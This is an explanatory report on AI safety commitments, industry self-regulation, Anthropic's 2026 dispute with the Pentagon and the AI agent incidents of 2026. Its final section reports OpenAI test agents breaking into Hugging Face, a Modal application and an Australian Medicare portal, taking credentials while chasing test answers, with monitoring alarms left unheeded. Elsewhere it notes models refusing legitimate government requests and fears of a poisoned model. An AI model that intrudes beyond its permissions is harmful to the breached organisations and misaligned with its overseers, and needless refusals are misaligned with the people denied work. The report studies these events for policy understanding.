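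In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards because it could not rule out through testing that the model would help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had not kept its original promise about the fourth level. Anthropic had described in general terms which capabilities would require that level, but had not provided the detailed warning signs it had also promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had changed the system in October 2024. It had disclosed the change, but in a marked-up PDF that few people outside the company were likely to read.

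The versions of Anthropic's safety policy also differ in how they treat competitors. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being on course to cause a global catastrophe. Under the October 2024 version, it might lower its safeguards if any other developer had passed or was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the promise to stop training whenever safeguards were not ready, and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

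OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, allowed it to release a model only if the remaining risk was medium or lower. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 has a looser condition. The company said that some safeguards do society little good unless every developer adopts them, and that its own adoption may depend on what others do.

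AI companies have a reasonable argument for making their safety pledges conditional on what competitors do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *Time* in February 2026 that it made little sense to bind the company alone while competitors raced ahead. If only the careful developers stop, the careless ones will set the pace of development. A party in a security dilemma should hold back only if it expects the other to, and a conditional pledge makes that condition explicit.

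But none of the three companies lets an outsider decide whether the condition has been met. One of them could wrongly conclude that a rival has released a dangerous model without proper safeguards, and relax its own. The rival, unaware of the mistake, would then see a competitor lowering its standards and do the same. All three frameworks allow this sequence of misperception and misunderstanding, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe.

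The original promise to stop, whatever others did, was also valuable because keeping it would have been expensive, so it could have become a costly signal. Anthropic withdrew it before it had cost much, so outsiders never learned whether the company would have kept it.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes its index about twice a year to put pressure on the companies. For the July 2026 edition, it collected public documents and sent each company a survey. Seven outside reviewers then graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute publishes the average grades and keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. The table shows the published overall grades and the grades for two of the six areas. Existential safety here means preparations to stop very capable AI from escaping human control.

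| **Company** | **Overall** | **Safety framework** | **Existential safety** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. They called this moving the goalposts. They also found that the companies' frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. OpenAI's leadership, for example, can overrule its safety advisory group.

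Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* describes some of the index's weaknesses. The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and several reviewers share its concerns. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that publish their models for anyone to run, because their customers choose the safeguards.

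Ten of the 37 indicators concern how much information a company shares, so a careful but secretive company would get a poor grade. This makes the grades a flawed measure of safety, but a less flawed measure of whether outsiders have grounds to trust a company. The finding about the pause pledges is more reliable than the grades because anyone can check it against the companies' own documents.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

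On 28 July 2026, employees of competing companies published a joint letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), it had 1,134 signatories on the first day, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. By 2 August, Willison (2026) had counted 1,324. They included Amodei, Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

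In an open letter, employees of major AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explained that the tools were for use if a slowdown ever became necessary. The headline of CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) therefore made the letter sound stronger than it was. OpenAI endorsed the idea in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, and offered to help with government-led work.

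The letter was a weak signal of what any company would do, because it committed nobody to anything. But it showed each company that many people at its rivals, some very senior, wanted the option of slowing down.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Another was that OpenAI's agents had hacked outside companies during a test in July. Amodei proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would get permanent, employee-like access to each company, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an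 understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Within days, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis also expressed support, but that President Trump rejected a slowdown and Beijing dismissed the call as a Cold War tactic.

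The companies had agreed on a goal but had set no limit that a company could violate. Embedded evaluators are the only one of the three steps that a company can take without putting itself at a disadvantage to a rival that keeps racing, which may explain why the companies started there.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six executives signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Amodei, Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, and neither did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

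The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the accord. Each company will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and an internal team will check that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment, and an independent committee of the board will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet and set common standards. None of the four measures concerns the pace of development.

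Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) noted. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the companies were already doing, or had promised to do, some of what the accord calls for. On the day of the signing, Trump also said that the government would not restrict AI development.

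The accord changed the position of the administration, which had been suspicious of outside evaluators. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that officials distrusted these groups because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, had dismissed their assessments as pseudoscience. Trump has now endorsed audits in principle, which a future Congress could build on.

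### What the evaluators may see

Before the accord, in August 2025, the rivals Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of tests on each other's models, run with some of the usual safeguards relaxed (PYMNTS, *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*). Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's models were at least as well behaved as its own, and that two others sometimes helped too readily with misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but weaker at resisting attempts to trick them. Because the tests covered only models that were already public, they gave away little about what either company was working on, but they also could not show whether either was being careful with its next model.

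Under an arrangement that Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand that METR remove certain narrow kinds of information, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees.

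Other evaluators have less freedom. The non-profit SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier tried to get significant control over what evaluators could publish because they worried about trade secrets.

This same transparency-security trade-off kept inspectors out of drug companies, but here the two sides have partly worked around it. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR has also separated the team from its other staff. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model suggests a further reason for such rules, since an evaluator who moved between companies could otherwise reveal to each how far ahead the others were.

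In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks that with these exclusions the companies are giving evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised. Anthropic says it will generally try to share details of the architecture when the stakes justify it, but Anthropic decides when they do. It also chose METR and can presumably end the arrangement, whereas Iraq could not choose its inspectors.

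### Amodei's plan for a law

On 30 November Amodei followed up with an outline for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because Amodei believes companies can build it safely. Under the outline, companies would have to assess the risks before training or using advanced models, and let evaluators in. The government could block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, and would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, thinks slowing down is not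 enough.

Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait of its own and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It is unclear whether these are costly signals. The wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants for everybody, and outsiders cannot easily tell when the training would otherwise have begun. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after the announcement. If investors were rewarding the delay, it does not show that Anthropic would slow down at a loss. Still, six weeks is a long time in this industry, and a company that cared only about its lead would not have chosen this delay.

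### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it and uses them for its own benefit. David Sacks alleged this a day after Amodei's September essay. In a post quoted at length in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier and can slow down whenever they like. If they insist on government approval, antitrust relief and evaluators for competitors who are well behind, he suspects they want a cartel.

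Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that audits burden start-ups more than large companies because an audit costs both about the same. Legal liability, which the September essay did not mention, instead grows with the harm a company's products do. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* questions METR's independence. It reports that METR receives some of its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Amodei's sister Daniela. METR says it takes no money from AI companies.

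Amodei answers the point about liability in his second essay. In passages that thezvi quotes, he argues that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they obeyed every AI law, and that federal rules should mostly let states set stricter ones. He also concedes that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves.

A draft bill that Anthropic had privately given to some congressional offices leaked in the autumn, and part of it overrode state rules. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, replied that Anthropic would revise that part and that the draft preserved state law on liability. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi still objected that the proposed federal standard was too weak to justify overriding the states at all. The episode gave critics a reason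 to think that the company asked for less in private than in public.

Sacks's advice to "go ahead" doesn't account for competition between the duopoly's two members, Anthropic and OpenAI. If either slows down alone, the other gains. They could promise each other to slow down together, but antitrust law may forbid that, which is why Amodei wants the government involved.

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, fewer competitors mean less danger, so a rule that keeps newcomers out would appeal to a company that sincerely fears a disaster as well as to one that wants a monopoly. The rule's effect on start-ups is therefore weak evidence of why Anthropic supports it. A better test of the leading companies' motives would be whether they accept terms that disadvantage them, such as full liability and evaluators they did not choose. Anthropic has accepted full liability on paper, but has not yet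 accepted evaluators it did not choose.

### What happened in two older industries

Trump said the companies that signed the accord are "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). American industries have tried this before, with very different results.

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the companies that ran American nuclear power plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include engineers borrowed from other operators, inspect and grade every plant about once every two years. The chief executives hear the grades at a meeting with their peers, but the public does not see them. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because every operator knew that another accident anywhere could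 end the industry.

Besides causing embarrassment, poor INPO ratings could affect a plant's insurance, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close the plant. In 1987 the commission shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had been criticising the plant for years without much effect. After the shutdown, INPO's president took the complaints to the owner's board of directors, and the company's top executives soon left. Plants had far fewer emergency shutdowns in the decade after INPO's founding, but this was not entirely due to INPO, since the commission had also become stricter.

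The American chemical industry began its Responsible Care programme in 1988, four years after a gas leak at an American-owned plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the main trade association had to endorse the programme's principles and work towards codes of good practice. At first no outsider checked whether members complied, and the association did not punish those that failed to.

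*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. It used the reports on toxic emissions that American factories must file with the government. Members tended to pollute more for their size and sector to begin with, and they then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that the programme had attracted companies that wanted the reputation without the effort, and that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. The industry association that ran the programme later made outside certification compulsory.

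Like the nuclear operators, the AI companies are few, and a disaster at one would hurt the rest. But American electricity companies in the 1980s mostly had regional monopolies, so an engineer from one could inspect another's plant without learning anything useful to a competitor. AI companies compete for the same customers, which makes inspection by rivals much less attractive than inspection by a group like METR.

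The accord's provisions are closer to those of the chemical industry's early Responsible Care programme, though the accord requires outside assessment and that programme did not. The accord does not require auditors to report a serious problem to anyone except a committee of the company's own board, or oblige any insurer or regulator to act on their findings. Amodei's November plan, so far only an outline, would give the government the power to block a model, which is roughly the power the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had at Peach Bottom.

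## Anthropic and the US government in 2026

Amodei's November outline would let the US government block an unsafe AI model. Nine months earlier, the government had declared Anthropic a national security risk. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the military use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other. The lawsuits made public many of the emails and memos from the dispute.

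### How a contract negotiation became a public quarrel

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, used a special version, Claude Gov. Its terms of use allowed some uses forbidden to ordinary customers, such as offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

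That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every limit and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei argued in emails that surveillance law was written before AI made it so easy to watch people, and that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the Pentagon denied wanting either mass surveillance or weapons without human involvement. It objected to letting a supplier decide. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

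Two incidents made the Pentagon more suspicious. The first was a meeting in December, where Anthropic's negotiators said they might allow exceptions to one of the company's two limits. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, took this to mean that officers would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. He later wrote that Anthropic had demanded an approval role in military operations. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for anything beyond the two limits.

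The other incident concerned an overseas operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), citing press reports in the court record, identifies it as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. An Anthropic executive commented to a software supplier on Claude's part in the operation, and Michael took the comment as a challenge to the operation. Nobody has established whether the executive doubted the legality of the use, Claude's ability to do the job, or something else. Before the February orders, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

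Both incidents look like misperceptions, but Michael described them in a memo meant to justify a decision Hegseth had already announced, so he had a reason to put the worst interpretation on them.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. These threats contradict each other, since one treats the company as a danger to the military and the other as essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump issued his order, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from dealing with Anthropic.

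### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws with similar wording. Both required him to find that excluding the company was necessary for national security and that no milder measure was reasonably available.

| | **Section 3252 (2010)** | **Section 4713 (2018)** |
|---|---|---|
| **Who poses the risk** | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| **What they might do** | sabotage, maliciously add functions "or otherwise subvert" a system | sabotage, maliciously add functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
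| **Where Anthropic sued** | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| **Result** | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

The 2018 law normally gives a supplier notice and a chance to reply before the government acts, but an agency can postpone both if the matter is urgent. Hegseth determined that this matter was urgent and signed his formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it did not receive the document until 19 March.

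### The ruling in California

Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's orders on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim in August. She found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated 2 March, the first working day after Hegseth announced the designation. Pentagon regulations assign this risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael did it himself while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

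His main argument was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic's managers testified that this was impossible because the company cannot see, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the military's systems. Anthropic cannot patch the model as it would ordinary software, so any update is a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government offered no evidence against this and dropped the argument. It said instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future model. But it conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and its only objection specific to Anthropic was that it did not trust the company.

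Lin concluded that this distrust was a response to criticism. Michael had written that the risk increased when Anthropic began to behave in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". But on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which suggested that he was not very worried about the risk.

Lin therefore ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and the Fifth by not giving it a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Section 3252 covers covert sabotage, not a supplier's open refusal of a contract term. The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic, because no law allowed it. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers.

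In her Fifth Amendment ruling, Lin wrote that the Pentagon had misunderstood how Claude works, and that Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake had it known. The joint commissions under the Cold War treaties gave each side this kind of chance to explain what had alarmed the other. But an explanation helps only if the mistake was the real reason for the designation. When the Pentagon could no longer defend its claim about disabling Claude, it found another reason and kept the designation. This supports Lin's view that the security argument was a pretext, although an official who sincerely distrusted the company might have done the same.

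### The ruling in Washington

The appeals court in Washington had been more sympathetic to the government from the start, and in April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering with the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war.

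In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. Their decision depends on the word "manipulate". Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks. He accepted that the company's intentions were noble. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion that Anthropic lacked a bad motive but thought that the 2018 law did not require one.

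Katsas also thought the Pentagon had good reason to worry. Claude had refused requests from government users before, and Anthropic might again train its limits into a model, causing a defence system to "fail to engage" when needed. The known refusals are weak evidence for this. In the incident that government lawyers cited most, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude in 2025, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. However, the refusals do show that a restriction trained into a model can unintentionally stop legitimate work.

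The majority rejected Anthropic's other arguments too. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the judges let Hegseth stop using Claude altogether instead of reviewing each military use separately. They doubted that the designation had hurt the company's reputation much, because its reported value had since risen above $900 billion. They also thought the need for speed justified acting first and hearing Anthropic afterwards.

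On free speech, the two courts drew opposite conclusions from some of the same facts. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei criticised its plans in public. Katsas took this as evidence that the Pentagon objected to the contract terms, not the criticism. Lin thought officials were willing to make a deal quietly once they had punished the company publicly. Her reading fits the email of 4 March better, and Michael gave the press campaign as a reason in his memo. But Katsas is right that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without reprisal, and that the trouble began when it refused a contract term.

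Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, "sabotage" and "maliciously", so the law covers only hostile or deceptive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor that insists on a limit the secretary dislikes must give in or risk being treated as a national security threat. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her as doubting that this was "the scenario the Congress had in mind".

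Under the majority's very broad definition, other leading AI companies also manipulate their products, because they too train their models to refuse some requests. The law then hardly limits which of them the Pentagon may exclude. The drawback of Henderson's reading is that the Pentagon could not use this power against a well-meaning supplier whose product might fail in combat, although it could still end its own contract with that supplier.

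On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work. Other agencies can use Claude, and contractors can use it in the rest of their business.

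### What the Pentagon had reason to fear

The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes the government's case without accusing Anthropic of anything. It argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter a technology the armed forces depend on can endanger an operation without intending sabotage. It adds that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, not to Amodei, who was not elected, and that an officer in combat cannot wait for a company to decide whether an exception is justified.

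Any customer that relies on its supplier's servers can lose access to a model. In June 2026, for example, a suspension cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's models. The Pentagon is less exposed because it decides when to replace the version it is running, but it still worries about what a new model might contain.

Testing addresses part of that worry. If a new model refused one legitimate request in a hundred, 500 realistic test prompts would reveal the problem more than 99% of the time. But if it refused only in a rare situation no tester had thought of, even a million prompts might miss it. The government did not show that its tests were inadequate or report that its audit of Anthropic's existing technology had found anything wrong. Still, nobody can yet inspect a large model and list everything it will refuse to do.

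Anthropic's refusal may even have made the Pentagon more nervous. The company estimated that the full set of orders would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and a company that only wanted to look principled would probably have signed. Unlike most of the industry's safety pledges, the refusal was a costly signal that showed Anthropic meant what it had said about the two limits. The Pentagon took this as a sign that Anthropic might also train those limits into its models.

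### What Anthropic could not see

Once the Pentagon had a model, Anthropic could not technically enforce its terms or directly see how anyone used the model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treats both points as undisputed. Claude Gov keeps a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. The company relied on the Pentagon's word and on what it could learn from other contractors. When one of its executives tried to learn more from contractors in January, the Pentagon held the executive's comment against the company.

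The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. Hegseth had given the Pentagon up to six months to stop using Claude, and the model was reportedly still running in Maven, Palantir's software for helping the military select targets. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike during the war hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children.

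Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir has said there is no evidence its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one.

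Even if Claude helped to choose the target, the strike may not have broken Anthropic's terms, which prohibited weapons that act without a human decision. But if officers approve targets faster than they can check them, a system can be close to autonomous in practice even though a human approves every strike. Only someone with access to the records could tell whether this had happened, so Anthropic could not find out whether the strike broke its terms.

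A developer also has to trust the government's idea of what is lawful. The Pentagon argued that the law already protects Americans from abuse, but Amodei argued that the law does not yet cover some of what AI can do. If the Pentagon had no interest in the two prohibited uses, accepting the limits would have barely restricted it in practice and would have reassured Anthropic. But accepting them would also have set a precedent for every other supplier to ask for its own limits, so the refusal is only weak evidence that the Pentagon planned such uses.

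Each side asked for trust but offered little that the other could check. The Pentagon could test Claude but could not rule out a hidden refusal, and Anthropic could not check anything. A third party with security clearance, such as the Pentagon's inspector general, might be able to use Claude Gov's logs to report whether the military had kept to the limits. Anthropic would learn nothing about operations, and no officer would have to call the company for permission. But this would require the Pentagon to accept some limits, which it has refused to do.

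### What happened to cooperation

Within a week of Trump's order, the State and Treasury departments and several other agencies had cut off Claude or told staff to stop using it. The agency in charge of America's nuclear weapons stockpile sent Anthropic stop-work orders. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company to ask what the orders meant for them, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Lin's injunction in March limited the losses.

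The dispute also worsened relations between the AI companies. OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a memo to staff that leaked a few days later, Amodei called the safeguards in that agreement "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about them. But a group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, supported Anthropic in the Washington case, and 38 people who work at major AI companies told the California court that the government's actions would discourage experts from discussing the dangers of AI.

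Cooperation on security recovered quickly. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model offered for defensive cybersecurity work. It had briefed senior officials at several agencies before anyone outside the company could use the model, and it later gave government partners access. On 17 April Amodei and White House officials discussed working together, and news reports said the National Security Agency was already using Mythos. Both sides had an interest in this work and could do it without first settling their argument about weapons and surveillance. But when the Pentagon stops using Claude, it loses a reason to test each new version for its own purposes.

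Other effects are still predictions. National Law Review points out that the government could now treat ordinary commercial practices, such as cutting off a customer who does not pay, as supply-chain risks. A second National Law Review article, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, suggests that other American suppliers could be designated next if their restrictions get in the military's way. Lyskawa (2026) says in *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* that contractors may also become more careful about making their disputes with the Pentagon public.

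The last prediction matters most for safety, because Anthropic's refusal was partly a warning about its own product. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The armed forces need such warnings from suppliers, who often know a model's weaknesses best, but a company that expects to be punished for an unwelcome warning may withhold it. Anthropic has continued to speak out. Amodei called for slower AI development in September, and he signed the White House accord four days after losing the appeal. But Anthropic is rich and the government wants its models, so its example will not reassure a small supplier that depends on the Pentagon for most of its income.

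## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and public opinion

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An AI agent is a model that can act on a computer, for instance by running programs or filling in forms. Over the next three months OpenAI and Anthropic reported many more cases in which their agents had acted on outside systems without permission. Some of the affected organisations had not noticed. A company that found such a case, much like a military supplier that knows its product's weaknesses, could report the problem and risk punishment, or keep quiet and perhaps never be found out.

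### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The agents were taking a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it in an isolated environment with some of the usual safeguards switched off, to see what the models could do at their best. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents rarely gave up on a task, even when it seemed impossible, and some went looking for solutions on other companies' systems. Most already had the right answer but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had got it, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

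OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to the test but decided not to stop it, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. In early July the agents overloaded an internal service until it failed. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July.

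OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the incident had affected its data, not yet knowing that its own agents were responsible. Another alarm on 19 July led OpenAI's investigators to a set of Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed the next day that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. When OpenAI told the public on 21 July, it had known for nearly two months that some of its agents were misbehaving, but had learned only the day before that they had attacked anyone.

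Accounts of the attack's size differ partly because they count different things. In its technical report, OpenAI found that agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* gives Hugging Face's count of roughly 17,600 actions over two and a half days. The Decoder also mentions credentials on four other platforms, while OpenAI describes agents getting into two places besides Hugging Face: a customer's application on the cloud service Modal and a user's account on an unnamed service. The counts of four and two can both be right, since an agent can obtain a login without doing much with it.

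Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI also asked the non-profits METR and Redwood Research for an independent analysis, but only of events between 7 and 13 July, as Fortune (2026) reported. That period leaves out the sighting in May and the alarm in June, so OpenAI is itself reviewing the most embarrassing question, why nobody acted on them.

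### The Australian health data portal

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its older records for similar cases, and by 12 August it had found one in Australia. An agent assigned to research government spending on skin medicines had got into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. News reports give the date as 18 or 19 June because it was early on 19 June in Australia but still 18 June in California. The agent read internal files and wrote some of its own, but OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patient records.

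Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what followed. On 10 September OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff opened the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, told reporters in New York about it on 23 September and criticised OpenAI for the delay.

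TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* puts that delay at 84 days. OpenAI did not know about the breach for the first 55 days, then took another 29 to disclose it. The Australian agency had not noticed the intrusion either, and Albanese said the investigation would look into this too.

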